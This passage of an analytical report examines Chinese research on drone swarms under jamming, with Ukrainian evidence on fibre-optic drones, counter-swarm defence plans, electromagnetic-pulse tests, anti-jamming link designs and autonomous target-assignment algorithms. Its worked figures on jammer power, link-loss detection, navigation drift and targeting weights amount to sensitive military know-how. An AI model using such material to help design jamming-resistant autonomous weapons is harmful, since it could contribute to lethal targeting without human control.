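Drone makers and pilots also moved to other frequencies. Molloy reports that most FPV control links used 868 or 915 MHz in 2023, but that by 2025 they ranged from about 300 to 1,200 MHz. Neither army has nearly enough jammers to cover the wider range, so there are gaps in the jamming along the front. Step 2 of the Chinese argument, that operator links will fail, therefore holds in Ukraine only in some places, on some frequencies and in some weeks.

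People still do most of the steering. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), the American think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) says one FPV strike takes three to six people. Each drone has its own pilot, and the team also includes someone to watch the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, a payload engineer and a commander who decides on the attack.

CSIS agrees with the Chinese authors that this dependence is dangerous. It says most drones that lose the link fall out of the sky or drift off course. It also says that nobody has yet fielded a drone that can do the whole job alone, from planning the route to choosing the target, though Russia's V2U has come closest. But the same paper later describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems", which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement. The V2U may be an important exception, but CSIS's account is too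 inconsistent to show how much the drone does without a human.

Autonomy has spread mainly in the last part of the flight. With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone by video, picks a target and locks onto it. Software on board then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails. The pilot needs this help most near the target, where the drone is low, trees and buildings block the radio, and any jammer protecting the target is close. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI at the front is used for narrow tasks, such as tracking targets and correcting routes, while people still decide whether to kill. CSIS calls target recognition and navigation aids routine in Ukraine.

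At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. With terminal guidance, a person has already chosen the target, and the software only has to keep tracking it for that time. A swarm that loses its operator half an hour from a moving target has to find the target again by itself. Success with terminal guidance is therefore good evidence that a drone can survive a short break in the link, but not that a swarm can search for targets and attack them by itself.

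### Fibre-optic drones keep the pilot in control

A pilot can avoid radio jamming by controlling a drone through a thin fibre-optic cable that unwinds as the drone flies. The cable carries commands to the drone and video back. Radio jammers have no effect on it, and the drone is harder to detect because it gives off no radio control signal.

In March 2024 Zhao Hanqing, a reporter for the state-run news site Huanqiu, described a Russian FPV drone that Ukrainians had found with a 10 km spool of optical fiber. An unnamed Chinese drone specialist told Zhao that the technology was simple, that the spool looked like a cheap one made for indoor instruments, and that suitable control protocols were already on the market. The specialist called it a "small trick" with limited uses but suggested that China borrow the idea and keep such improvised solutions in reserve alongside standard military equipment.

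That summer, Ukrainian forces advanced into Russia's Kursk region with enough jammers to disable Russian reconnaissance drones and FPVs. Russia responded with fibre-optic drones (Oncea, 2025, *Russia Turns To Fiber Optic Drones, Ukraine Looks For Response*). Oncea calls this their first known use in combat, although the drone in Zhao's report had turned up months earlier. Kursk is about as close as the war has come to a direct test of the Chinese argument. When Russia lost its operator links to jamming, it turned to a cable that kept its pilots in control. By August 2025 both sides were using these drones regularly, according to TWZ's *Fiber Optic FPV Drones Featured In Navy Electronic Warfare Exercise*.

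Song Meiyang and Xiao Yuanfeng detail the drawbacks of fibre-optic drones in a *PLA Daily* article that Huanqiu reposted in February 2025. They note that cables in Ukraine are typically 5 or 10 km long, which limits the drone's reach and forces the operator to work close to the enemy. The drone has to fly more slowly and turn more gently to avoid breaking the fibre. Trees and bushes can snag the fibre, its weight reduces the payload, and pilots need more training. Song and Xiao still expect the drones to spread as makers develop lighter and stronger fibre. They mention neither swarms nor autonomy. Their remedy for jamming is a better connection to the pilot, whereas *PLA Daily* looked to AI a year later.

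Woods are less of an obstacle to fiber-optic drones than Song and Xiao suggest. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, told RFE/RL in *Fiber-Optic Drones The New Must-Have In Ukraine War* that soldiers used to travel safely on forest roads because the trees blocked the enemy's radio signals. A drone controlled by cable can fly there, provided the cable doesn't catch on a branch.

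Distance is harder to overcome. RFE/RL gives a top speed of 60 km/h and a range of 10 km. Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarms* (2026) summarises a *60 Minutes* report that puts the zone along the front where drones hunt people and vehicles at 10 miles (16 km) wide or more. Ordinary coated fibre a quarter of a millimetre thick weighs roughly 70 grams per kilometre, so 16 km of it would weigh about 1.1 kg, and flying that far at top speed would take about 16 minutes.

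| Distance | Weight of fibre, without spool | Flight time at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km (longer cables in Ukraine) | 0.7 kg | 10 minutes |
| 16 km (zone along the front) | 1.1 kg | 16 minutes |
| 50 km | 3.5 kg | 50 minutes |
| 130 km (Taiwan Strait at its narrowest) | 9.1 kg | 2 hours 10 minutes |

A small quadcopter could not lift nine kilograms of fibre plus a warhead, or stay in the air for two hours. Fibre could still be useful to troops who had already landed on Taiwan, or to boats close to the shore. The PLA is interested in fibre-optic drones despite these limits. Militarnyi's *China’s military is training with fiber-optic drones and homing systems* describes Chinese troops showing reporters fibre-optic FPV drones, and an instructor demonstrating one that locks onto targets automatically.

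The number of drones is the other limit on fibre-optic control. Forty-eight drones would need 48 cables and, with the methods used in Ukraine, 48 pilots, and the cables would tangle if the formation kept crossing and turning. Within about 10 km, fibre therefore removes jamming as a reason for autonomy, but speed and numbers remain reasons for it.

Fibre-optic links have not replaced radio either. Kostiuk and colleagues write that fibre made the electronic warfare race obsolete, but one of the specialists Molloy interviewed said radio-controlled FPV drones were still relevant. Both armies still put effort into new frequencies, which suggests that the specialist is right.

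### How far the lessons reach

Most drones in Ukraine fly singly or in small groups, and people coordinate them. The war has therefore tested operator links on an enormous scale but inter-drone links very little. Authors can't cite Ukraine as evidence that a swarm will hold together after losing its operator link. Kostiuk and colleagues even conclude from the war that small teams of people and machines are more practical than swarms, given the current limits on communications and reliability.

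Cheung and McReynolds found that Chinese authors had come to see Russia's attacks with Shahed-136 drones as proof of swarm tactics in combat. CSIS counts about 5,300 Shahed-type drones in October 2025, or roughly 170 a day. But the basic Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch, and launching many at once is a salvo rather than a swarm. If anything, these attacks show that an army can mount a mass strike without an operator link, coordination between drones or a machine that chooses the target.

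There is one claim that a Chinese swarm held together under jamming in a real war. Cheung and McReynolds cite reports that the Jiutian drone carrier released 200 micro-drones in Syria and that they kept 95 per cent of their formation despite heavy interference. The reports appeared on Baijiahao, a Chinese platform for self-published articles, which is far too weak a source for such a remarkable claim.

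Operator links would be harder to maintain in a war over Taiwan. Drones from the mainland would have to cross at least 130 km of water, so operators would need a satellite or an airborne relay to command them. Molloy notes that a growing number of drones in Ukraine carry SIM cards and use the local mobile network as a second link, but there is no such network in the middle of the strait. Adapting to jamming takes weeks in Ukraine, and a landing on Taiwan could succeed or fail before anyone had time to change the radios.

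Kostiuk and colleagues warn that Ukraine depends heavily on a single commercial satellite provider. China has its own satellites, which no foreign company can switch off, but its opponent would have far better means of jamming or attacking them than Ukraine has. American jammers would also be on ships and aircraft instead of spread along a trench line, so the gaps that pilots exploit in Ukraine might be wider or might not exist, and the land war offers little basis for guessing which. In *Unmanned Systems in the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a master's thesis from Taiwan, Hrechko (2026) also raises the question of how well Ukrainian methods would transfer to the sea.

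These differences make link-independent autonomy more attractive in the Pacific than it has been in Ukraine, but they are a weaker argument for letting a swarm choose its targets. ISW expects the PLA to use swarms to overwhelm air defences on Taiwan or at American bases in the region. Planners can pick many of those targets, such as fixed radars, before launch, but the swarm would still have to find mobile launchers and ships during its flight. Espreso (2024) reported that in November 2024 the Chinese air force opened a national competition for drones that can tell real targets from decoys under jamming. This suggests that the air force knew the task was difficult and was not yet satisfied with the drones it had.

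## Chinese plans and tests for jamming enemy swarms

Chinese military engineers also study how to defend against swarms, and most of the methods they propose involve cutting the swarm's communications. This gives PLA authors another reason, besides foreign wars, to expect operator links to fail, because an officer who plans to cut an enemy's links should expect the enemy to try to cut China's. That connection is a reader's inference, since these engineers write mainly about defeating swarms and say little about how China should use its own.

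A defender can cut the link between a swarm and its operator or the links between the drones. Autonomy that lets the swarm work without its operator protects it only against the loss of the operator link.

### A defence in four stages

*Analysis of Anti-UAV Swarm Warfare Tactics and Battle Methods Utilization* (2024), by Wu, Xie and Qi of the PLA's Unit 63893 in Luoyang, sets out tactics against an approaching swarm. CNA, which credits the paper to Xie Weipeng and colleagues, describes a four-stage defence. The flight times here assume a drone speed of 50 metres per second (180 km/h).

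| Distance | What the defender does | Time the swarm takes to cross | Links under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 200 km | Finds the control stations and strikes the launch platforms | – | None by jamming |
| 200 to 50 km | Jams or deceives the swarm's links | 50 minutes | Operator link and inter-drone links |
| 50 to 5 km | Uses directional interference and microwaves | 15 minutes | Either, depending on the aim and frequency |
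| Under 5 km | Jams the swarm's communications | 100 seconds | Probably the inter-drone links above all |

The entries for the last two stages in the right-hand column are an interpretation.

The strikes in the first stage would also work against an autonomous swarm, because the defender could sink the ship carrying the drones before they launch. Finding the control stations matters less if the swarm needs no orders after launch.

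In the second stage the defender attacks both links, but the inter-drone links are much harder to jam because the drones are close to each other, while the operator is far away. A jammer 50 km away needs 10,000 times a drone's transmitting power to match its signal at a neighbour half a kilometre off, if all the antennas are alike. The curve of the Earth also denies a jammer on a 20-metre mast a direct path to drones at a height of 100 m until they are about 60 km away, so for most of this stage the defender would need jammers on aircraft or far forward. The swarm may therefore spend much of those 50 minutes without an operator but with its own network intact, which is the situation the Chinese case for autonomy assumes.

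Within 5 km, the jammer needs at most a hundred times a drone's power, which is easy to supply, but the drones are then less than two minutes from the target. A swarm attacking a runway has little left to coordinate by that point, though jamming would still disrupt a swarm that was dividing moving targets among its drones until the last moment.

The five-page paper appeared in the journal of a research academy belonging to CETC, the state company whose engineers advertise drones that need no signal. It is good evidence of what three people at one PLA unit recommend, but it doesn't show that any air-defence force has adopted the plan.

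*Research on Anti-UAV Cluster Technology* (Wu, Qi and Xie, 2025), a later paper by the same authors, describes how to build a counter-swarm system. It says armed forces already use swarms widely for reconnaissance, deception, saturation attack and sealing off areas, which goes well beyond anything either army has done in Ukraine. Nearly the same list appears in *Development status and outlook of UAV clusters and anti-UAV clusters* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022), so the 2025 wording is probably borrowed and not fresh evidence.

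The 2022 review, whose lead author works at a NORINCO institute, also warns that counter-swarm technology and its use lag seriously behind swarms. If that is still true, step 2 of the argument for autonomy, that operator links will fail, is less certain than the defence plans suggest. But NORINCO sells counter-drone weapons, so its researchers have a commercial interest in reporting such a gap.

### Attacking the swarm as a single system

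*Resisting Drone "Swarms" as a Whole*, a *PLA Daily* essay that Huanqiu reposted in July 2022, gives the reasoning behind such plans. According to the essay, conventional air defences in foreign simulations could not see a swarm clearly, shoot all of it down or afford to keep trying. It attributes much of this failure to the habit of treating a swarm as many separate drones and trying to intercept each one.

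The essay recommends attacking the systems the drones share. In a joint operation, other forces would strike the swarm's rear control unit, data links and navigation support to isolate it from the rest of its army. They would also hunt for the "mother ship", a large platform that carries the drones and plans the attack from outside the defences. Small drones usually need one because they have little range or endurance.

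Other measures in the essay are meant to break the swarm apart. Jamming satellite navigation and communications between the drones would push them off course and disrupt their order. Decoys spread over a wide area would make them disperse. A superior friendly swarm could ram the formation. The remaining drones could then no longer gather in large numbers at one place and time, so the defender could deal with them zone by zone.

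The essay cites foreign trials from 2019 as evidence that combined methods work. In those trials, laser and high-power microwave weapons stopped all 80 drones, at most 20 in one engagement. Because these weapons attack the aircraft itself, the trials are weak evidence about jamming, and autonomy would not have saved the drones.

In a 2023 review quoted by CNA, Cheng Wenzheng, Zhang Pengfei and colleagues make a stronger claim, that a swarm loses most or all of its use when its communications are blocked. If they mean only the link to the operator, this is a strong reason to build swarms that can work without it. If they mean all communication, the claim also counts against such swarms, because a defender could make them almost useless by jamming the links between drones.

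Cheng and Zhang's conclusion is too sweeping. It holds for a swarm that has to search, share what it finds and divide up targets in flight, but drones that carry the coordinates of a fixed target can hit it without communicating, as Russia's Shahed attacks show.

### A simulation of jamming a flock

In *A Mechanism for Identifying and Suppressing the Emergent Flocking Behaviors* (2019), Liu, He and colleagues simulated an attack on the links among drones in a swarm. Most of the researchers worked at PLA institutions, including the Army Engineering University and the Naval Command College. They wrote that there was no effective defense against swarms at the time, and looked for one in the way drones fly together.

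Their swarm behaves like a flock of birds. The drones exchange positions, speeds and headings, and each follows the same rules: avoid hitting your neighbours, stay close to them and match their velocity. The control software adds up three terms:

steering command = spacing + velocity matching + guidance towards the target

A drone needs its neighbours' data to calculate the first two terms, so it cannot calculate them if a jammer blocks its receiver. It can calculate the third term by itself if it knows where it and the target are.

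In the scenario, terrorists launch several dozen drones at a military site. The drones fly at 50 m/s at a height of 1,000 m, with a target spacing of 30 m. The defender has radars and has placed a jammer near the site.

The defender first has to recognise that a flock is forming, using only what its sensors can see from outside. Liu and colleagues divide the airspace into cells and compare the share of the swarm in each cell at one time (p) with the share at another (q):

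D = 1 − Σ √(p × q)

The sum runs over all the cells. D is 0 if the drones have the same distribution both times, and 1 if the two distributions do not overlap. If half the drones are in one cell and half in another, and all of them then gather in the first, D is 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29. Liu and colleagues suggest a D of 0.25 as the signal to start jamming. Without jamming, D began to rise clearly about 10 seconds into their simulation and levelled off once the flock was stable.

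They then set the probability of successful jamming at 50 per cent and at 75 per cent. In both cases the drones that kept their links found one another and formed a new, stable swarm, while the jammed drones turned back towards their starting point and drifted apart. This result is more hopeful for swarm designers than the warning in *Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* that one broken link can bring down a whole network. The simulated drones could take on new neighbours as they moved, which a swarm with a fixed network cannot do.

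The effect depended heavily on when jamming began. When it began at 5 seconds, the flock never formed. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every drone flies in the same direction, agreement between the drones' headings stayed near 0.13, about what 50 drones with random headings would produce. Liu and colleagues still advise against jamming so early, because the scattered drones cover more sky and the defender needs more jammers to reach them.

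When jamming began at 55 seconds, it had no effect on the formation because the drones already had the same heading and speed. Liu and colleagues write that jamming at that stage cannot break up the flock but is still of some use, because drones that cannot share information have to fight separately and cannot mount a saturation attack.

The last part of that conclusion doesn't follow from the simulation. Drones that keep their formation will reach the target together, and a defender with too few missiles will have the same trouble stopping them whether or not they are exchanging data. But real drones would spread out more than the simulated ones, because the control equations include no wind or navigation error. At a spacing of 30 m, a drone flying 1 m/s faster than the one in front would catch up with it in half a minute.

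The results also depend on what the drones are assumed to do when they lose their link. In the tests at 50 and 75 per cent, jammed drones turned back. In the test with late jamming, Liu and colleagues assumed that they would continue to the target area. This choice determined whether jamming took drones out of the attack or only stopped them from sharing information. A PLA designer who read the study as advice for China's own swarms would have good reason to choose "continue", though the study does not address whether a commander should allow that.

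Defenders would find the method hard to use. They would have to act between roughly 10 and 55 seconds after the start, when the swarm has flown less than 3 km. The text puts the launch 100 km from the target, although the coordinates it gives, in northern Alabama, are only about 29 km apart. Even at 29 km, a jammer with similar antennas would need nearly a million times a drone's power to match the signal of a neighbour 30 m away. The model does not account for this problem because its probability of success is fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they gave the defender complete information about every drone's movements, and they propose studying incomplete information next.

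*On Countermeasures against Cooperative Fly of UAV Swarms* (Zhang, Bai and He, 2023) addresses part of the problem of distance. The defender measures the distance to the swarm, calculates how much the jamming will weaken over that distance, and sets the signal strength to match. A weak continuous signal is meant to delay the swarm, and a stronger one to break it up. This is still a simulation, so neither study shows how a real swarm would respond.

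### Pulses that disturb the sensors

A swarm without an operator depends on its sensors, and a strong electromagnetic pulse can disturb both the sensors and the links. A jammer transmits on the frequencies a radio uses, while an ultra-wideband pulse is a very short burst of energy across a wide range of frequencies. The pulse can enter a drone through its antennas, which engineers call the front door, or through cables and gaps in the casing, which they call the back door.

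*Investigation on the effect mechanism of ultra-wideband electromagnetic pulse on UAV swarms* (Wang, Chen and Zhao, 2026) reports an experiment that exposed a swarm of three quadcopters to pulses of 38.2 to 93.6 kilovolts per metre (kV/m), repeated 1 to 100 times a second. For comparison, engineering standards assume that a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere produces a peak of 50 kV/m on the ground. The team also modelled the quadcopter's body, antennas and wiring on a computer to find out how the energy got in, and checked the explanation against the flight logs.

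The pulses briefly disturbed the data link and caused compass errors and false readings from the obstacle-avoidance sensors. The field strength needed to cause each fault depended on the pulse rate. The drone was most sensitive to pulses entering through the ribbon cable to the gimbal, the stabilised camera mount. This cable picked up energy from all directions, and shorter pulses induced a higher voltage in it. The resulting sensor errors triggered the flight controller's protective measures.

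The outcome therefore depended on the drone's software as well as the pulse. A drone whose controller ignored implausible obstacle warnings might keep flying, at a greater risk of hitting another drone. Drones also differ in hardware. A cheap attack drone with a fixed camera has no gimbal cable, though its other cables can pick up a pulse.

Wang and colleagues conclude that if single drones lose a key function, the whole group could lose its coordination and collision avoidance. That is plausible for a dense formation, but three quadcopters are too few to demonstrate it. A larger swarm might lose a few members and close the gaps, as Liu and colleagues' simulated drones did.

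Other experiments make the effect on sensors more credible. Chen Yazhou, one of the 2026 team, had already published similar findings with two colleagues at the Army Engineering University in Shijiazhuang. *UAV intelligent electromagnetic attack and defense technology* (Wang, Ma and Chen, 2021) shows disturbed camera images, errors in a drone's air-pressure and inertial sensors, and damage to its data-link radio. A drone without satellite navigation relies on these sensors and cameras. In South Korea, *Analysis of High-Power Electromagnetic Pulses Effect on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that pulses made drones fail mainly through "soft-kill" disruption.

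Defenders can attack some drone sensors without radio energy. *Development of Counter-UAS Technologies in Low-Altitude Airspace* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review, lists sound waves among the ways to counter drones. Loud sound at the right pitch can shake the tiny vibrating parts of a gyroscope and produce false readings.

Sensor faults may do more harm to an autonomous drone than to one with a pilot. A pilot who still has video can see that the sky ahead is empty and override a false obstacle warning. Drones in a swarm could compare readings, so that one whose compass disagreed with those of ten neighbours would ignore it. But this works only if the pulse has missed most of the neighbours and the links between drones still work, and the defender in the four-stage plan is trying to jam those links.

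Distance limits the threat because a pulse's field weakens in proportion to it. A source that produces 93.6 kV/m at 10 m produces 38.2 kV/m at about 25 m and less than 1 kV/m at a kilometre. Producing 38.2 kV/m at 5 km would take a source some 500 times stronger than one that produces it at 10 m. Yet the four-stage plan brings in microwaves between 50 and 5 km. Pulse weapons would have to get much closer than that to work against drones like the ones in the experiment, perhaps carried by other drones.

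Microwaves tuned to a drone's data link may disrupt the link at longer range than they can disrupt the drone's sensors. Zhao, Cao and Feng (2026), in *Research progress on microwave effects of unmanned aerial vehicles*, explain that energy entering through the antenna (the "front door") reaches a sensitive amplifier, and that the field strength needed to disturb the drone depends on how closely the microwave frequency matches the drone's. They consider research on energy entering through gaps and cables (the "back door") insufficient. If the links are vulnerable at longer range, a swarm could have to fly a long way without its operator before its own instruments were in danger.

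China has begun to build weapons of this type. Defense One's *China’s counter-UAV efforts reveal more than technological advancement* (2025) reports that NORINCO showed a high-power microwave system, the Hurricane-3000, at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow. Its appearance there is weak evidence of how well it would work against a swarm in flight.

China's own swarms would be exposed to the same kind of attack. Lailari, Chen and Pak (2026), in *EMP Weapons Expose PRC Military Vulnerability*, argue that electromagnetic pulse weapons could blunt a Chinese assault on Taiwan, which they expect to rely on drone swarms early on. They report that Chinese scientists doubt whether effective protection is possible, but Wang and colleagues recommend shielding and filtering the most exposed connections. Shielding makes every drone heavier and more expensive, which weakens the case for swarms as cheap weapons.

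## Engineering studies of swarms that keep or lose their links

To counter jamming, Chinese researchers are working both on radio links that are harder to break and on swarms that need those links less. Stronger links keep a human operator involved, whereas a swarm that can work alone makes the operator easier to leave out. Most of the evidence comes from simulations at universities and state companies. Flight tests, such as those by the National University of Defense Technology, are rarer.

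### Ways to keep the link

The right method depends on the type of drone, and the review by Zhao and colleagues matches types to the interference they face and the measures that suit them.

| Type of drone | Main interference | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Micro and mini | Wi-Fi, loss of positioning | Frequency hopping, switching links |
| Multirotor | Interference on the link, obstacles | Frequency hopping, beamforming, relays |
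| Compound-wing (rotors and fixed wings) | Electromagnetic interference, conflicting sensors | Frequency hopping, better flight control, combined navigation |
| Fixed-wing | Interference from radar, jamming and spoofing | Beamforming, adaptive transmission, evasive manoeuvres |
| Large, long-endurance | Interference on satellite links, jamming | Redundant links, satellites working with ground stations, adaptive communication |

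Satellite links and redundancy appear only in the last row. The cheap drones that many PLA authors want for their swarms have to use simpler methods.

A jammer that doesn't know a radio's frequency-hopping sequence must either spread its power thinly over all the channels or concentrate it on some. If it blocks 30 of 100 channels, each hop has a 30 per cent chance of failing, but if the operator repeats a command on five hops, the chance that all five fail is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 per cent. Live video would need five times its normal data rate for the same protection.

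A more capable jammer follows the signal from one frequency to the next. At 1,000 hops a second, it has a millisecond to detect each hop and retune. Radio waves cover 5 km in about 17 microseconds, so the travel time gives the drones almost no protection, and they depend on the jammer being slow to detect and retune.

Drones can also search for clear channels together, which Zhao and colleagues call cooperative spectrum sensing. If each drone has a 60 per cent chance of noticing that a channel is jammed, the chance that at least one drone in five notices is 99 per cent. But if each drone wrongly reports a clear channel as jammed 10 per cent of the time, at least one of the five will do so 41 per cent of the time. The drones also need a working link between them to share their reports.

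Beamforming combines several small antennas so that their signals reinforce each other in one direction, which means the sender has to know where to point the beam. A beam 10 degrees wide is about 87 m across at a distance of 500 m, so it would miss a neighbour whose reported position was off by more than about 44 m to one side. A swarm without satellite navigation can easily have errors of that size. The drones could sweep their beams until they found one another, but that takes time.

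A jammer may adapt to what the drones do. Some researchers, including Han Chen and colleagues (2022), plan swarm networks with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on an opponent's choices. For example, a drone might have two channels, one carrying three messages a second and the other carrying one, and face a jammer that can block only one channel at a time. If the drone always uses the better channel, the jammer will block it. The drone does best by choosing at random and using the better channel only a quarter of the time, which gets an average of 0.75 messages a second through whichever channel the jammer blocks. If the jammer has enough power to block both, the choice of channel makes no difference.

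### Sending less as the link gets worse

Chen, Zhang and colleagues at CETC's 54th Research Institute in Shijiazhuang accept that a link will deteriorate, so they change what the drone sends over it (*Information Elastic Adaptation Method for Unmanned Systems Based on Communication Quality Assessment*, 2025). Their system measures signal strength, the share of bits received wrongly and the signal-to-noise ratio, then grades the link on a five-point scale.

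| Grade | Link capacity | What the drone sends | Data rate in the flight test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 Mb/s | Original video | 4.59 Mb/s |
| 2 | 4 Mb/s | Compressed video | 3.1 Mb/s |
| 3 | 2 Mb/s | More heavily compressed video | 1.59 Mb/s |
| 4 | 1 Mb/s | Images containing targets | 0.81 Mb/s |
| 5 | 512 kb/s | Short data messages | 33 kb/s |

The system also predicts the next grade so that the drone can switch in time. It makes two predictions, one by forecasting the three measurements and grading the forecast, and the other by forecasting from the grades of past moments. If the two predictions are close, the system averages them. Otherwise it waits for the next moment and tries again.

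Chen and colleagues recorded 1,000 sequences of nine moments each, trained their models on 80 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. The system graded the present link correctly 99 per cent of the time and predicted the next grade correctly 85 per cent of the time. The 99 per cent figure may be too high, because a random split can put one moment in the training data and the next moment from the same sequence, with almost identical readings, in the test data. The prediction, which was less accurate, would matter more under fast-changing jamming.

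In the flight test, the drone transmitted smoothly at all five grades. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method works in a strongly contested electromagnetic environment, but they do not describe a jammer, and they tested the data link of one drone rather than a swarm.

Grade 5 needs about a sixteenth of the capacity of grade 1, so with the same power and bandwidth, the link can tolerate about 12 dB more jamming or reach about four times as far against the same jammer. That would help an operator near the edge of a jammer's reach, but it would not make up the 30 dB by which the jamming exceeded the distant operator's signal in the first worked example.

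The important change for human control comes between grades 4 and 5. A person can still look at a picture of the target at grade 4 but gets only a message at grade 5, so anyone who approves an attack at grade 5 is relying on the drone's software to have identified the target correctly. The designers could have kept the picture at grade 5, because a compressed image of 50 kilobytes takes less than a second to send at that grade's full capacity and about 12 seconds at the rate in the flight test. Twelve seconds may be too long when the target is a moving vehicle, but not when it is a bridge.

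### Which links different kinds of swarm need

If the operator link fails completely, what the swarm can still do depends on how its drones coordinate. The American defence analyst Paul Scharre distinguishes four models of coordination.

| Model | How the drones coordinate | Links they need |
|---|---|---|
| Central | One planner collects the data and gives every drone its task | Between the planner and every drone |
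| Hierarchical | Leaders direct small groups and answer to a higher leader | Within each group and between leaders |
| Consensus | The drones exchange proposals until they agree, for example by auction | Between neighbours, for several rounds of messages |
| Emergent | Each drone reacts to the drones around it, like a bird in a flock | No radio link, if the drones can see one another |

None of these models needs an operator link for coordination if the planner or highest leader is airborne. They differ in how well they withstand the loss of links between drones. An emergent swarm with good cameras is the hardest to jam, but it is poorly suited to a detailed plan because a drone that only reacts to its neighbours has no information about which targets the rest of the swarm has already attacked.

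### What the swarm has to do alone

The swarm first has to detect that it has lost contact with its operator. Since an operator may be silent only because there are no orders to give, the control station often sends a short message, called a "heartbeat", at fixed intervals. A drone treats the link as lost after it misses a set number of heartbeats.

Suppose the station sends one heartbeat message a second and interference destroys 30 per cent of them at random. A drone that declares the link lost after three misses in a row raises a false alarm about every 50 seconds. If it waits for ten misses, false alarms are almost three days apart on average, but at 50 m/s it flies half a kilometre before it reacts. Real jamming tends to destroy many messages in a row, which makes it harder to choose how many misses to wait for. The drones should also check with one another, because one of them may still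 be in contact with the operator and can pass on orders.

If satellite signals are lost too, navigation also becomes a problem. The software can calculate speed and then position from the acceleration the inertial unit measures, but a small constant error e in the acceleration grows into a position error of ½et², where t is the time since the last good fix. If the sensor is wrong by 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the drone will be 18 m off after one minute and 1.8 km off after ten.

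A drone can slow the drift by using a camera to track how features on the ground move through the picture. With an error of 1 per cent of the distance flown, its position estimate would be 500 m off after 50 km. It can correct the estimate by matching the picture to a stored map, if the ground has features it can recognise. The sea has no fixed features, so a swarm crossing the Taiwan Strait would have to rely on its inertial sensors or other instruments for much of the way.

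Zhao and colleagues recommend combining different sensors and carrying spare ones, so that software can check readings against each other and reject a faulty one. One study they cite, by Cao Zhengyang and others (2023), presents a method for combining satellite, inertial and visual positioning across several drones. Extra sensors make every drone heavier and more expensive.

A drone can locate its neighbours by timing a radio signal between them or, if the radios are jammed, by using its camera. Distances alone fix the shape of a formation, but not where it is or which way it points, so a swarm can keep its formation while drifting off course. If the drones' position errors are independent, averaging the estimates from 25 drones reduces a typical error of 500 m to 100 m. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the drones share, such as a mistake in their map.

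The drones must then divide up the work again. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of the Research on UAV Swarm Confrontation under Incomplete Information*, give a simplified formula for assigning targets. The software looks for the assignment that makes J as large as possible:

J = Σ(w1 × Vj) − Σ(w2 × Ti)

- Vj is the gain from attacking target j, usually its value multiplied by the probability of destroying it.
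- Ti is the cost to drone i in distance flown, resources and time.
- w1 and w2 are weights that set how much gains and costs count.

Suppose a target has a value of 10 and a 60 per cent chance of being destroyed, so that V is 6, and the attack has a cost of 8. With both weights at 1, the attack would lower J, and the software would reject it. If a planner reduces w2 to 0.5, the cost counts as only 4 and the attack goes ahead. Xue and colleagues write that the weights control whether a drone follows a bold or a cautious strategy. Somebody has to choose them before launch. The formula also has no term for harm to civilians unless somebody adds one.

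Several methods in the review use a form of auction called the contract net protocol. One drone announces a task, the others bid, and the best bidder takes it. If lost links split ten drones into two groups that cannot communicate during the auction, both groups may attack the same radar and leave another alone. The drones could instead follow a rule fixed before launch, with certain drones always taking the northern targets, but such a rule cannot allow for losses in a group that is out of contact.

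When contact returns, the drones have to combine their information without counting the same report twice. Suppose one drone's sighting raises the odds that a radar is at a certain spot from even to 4 to 1, or 80 per cent confidence. The drone sends this report to a second drone, which passes it to a third, which sends it back to the first. If the first drone's software treats it as a new sighting, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, though no drone has looked again. Labelling every report with its original source and time prevents this. The software must also determine whether two sightings 400 m apart are of two radars, or of one radar seen by two drones with poor navigation.

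Xue and colleagues compare existing methods for these tasks and mark which can handle incomplete information about friendly drones, enemies or the surroundings. They list jamming as one cause of incomplete information, along with limited bandwidth and range, enemy deception, sudden obstacles and extreme weather.

| Task | Methods compared | Able to handle incomplete information |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which side has the advantage | 6 | 1 |
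| Predicting enemy movements | 5 | 1 |
| Assigning targets | 8 | 5 |
| Planning routes | 6 | 1 |
| Fighting as a group | 6 | 2 |

Research on target assignment is well ahead of research on the other tasks, but Xue and colleagues say most of it still assumes fixed targets. Jamming, though, is an argument for letting drones choose targets themselves mainly when the targets move. The reviewers, who work at the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and other civilian institutions, also find that simulated opponents adapt poorly and that most studies do not account for faulty drones, delayed information or outside interference.

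### HG-STR, a simulated swarm that searches and attacks

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) address moving targets and broken networks together in *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations under local observation*. They call their method HG-STR, for "heterogeneous graph spatio-temporal reasoning". They work at Northwestern Polytechnical University and Xidian University, both in Xi'an. Northwestern Polytechnical does a great deal of defence research but, like Beihang, answers to a civilian ministry. The paper appeared online in May 2026 in *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica*, the Chinese aeronautics journal that also published the review by Zhao and colleagues.

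Zhang and colleagues start from two difficulties. In a heavily contested environment, the swarm's network keeps breaking into different fragments. The number of drones and targets also keeps changing, but an ordinary neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so a program trained for ten drones and five targets cannot be used unchanged with nine drones and seven targets.

A graph, in the mathematical sense of points joined by lines, can grow and shrink. In HG-STR each drone has its own graph of the situation around it. The points represent drones, moving targets and areas to search. The graph is "heterogeneous" because it has several kinds of points and lines, so the software can treat the relation between two drones differently from the relation between a drone and a target. It reaches a decision in four steps:

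1. A type of neural network called a graph transformer works out how much each related point matters. If three points score 2, 1 and 0, for example, the usual formula gives them weights of 67, 24 and 9 per cent.
2. A memory unit combines the result with what the drone observed earlier, so that a short gap in its observations doesn't make it switch back and forth between plans.
3. A communication module selects the most useful information from other drones and combines it, which matters when the links can carry little.
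4. A "pointer" network scores the available choices and picks one, however many there are. Further outputs decide how much of a limited resource to commit.

The memory in the second step can be written as:

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × new information

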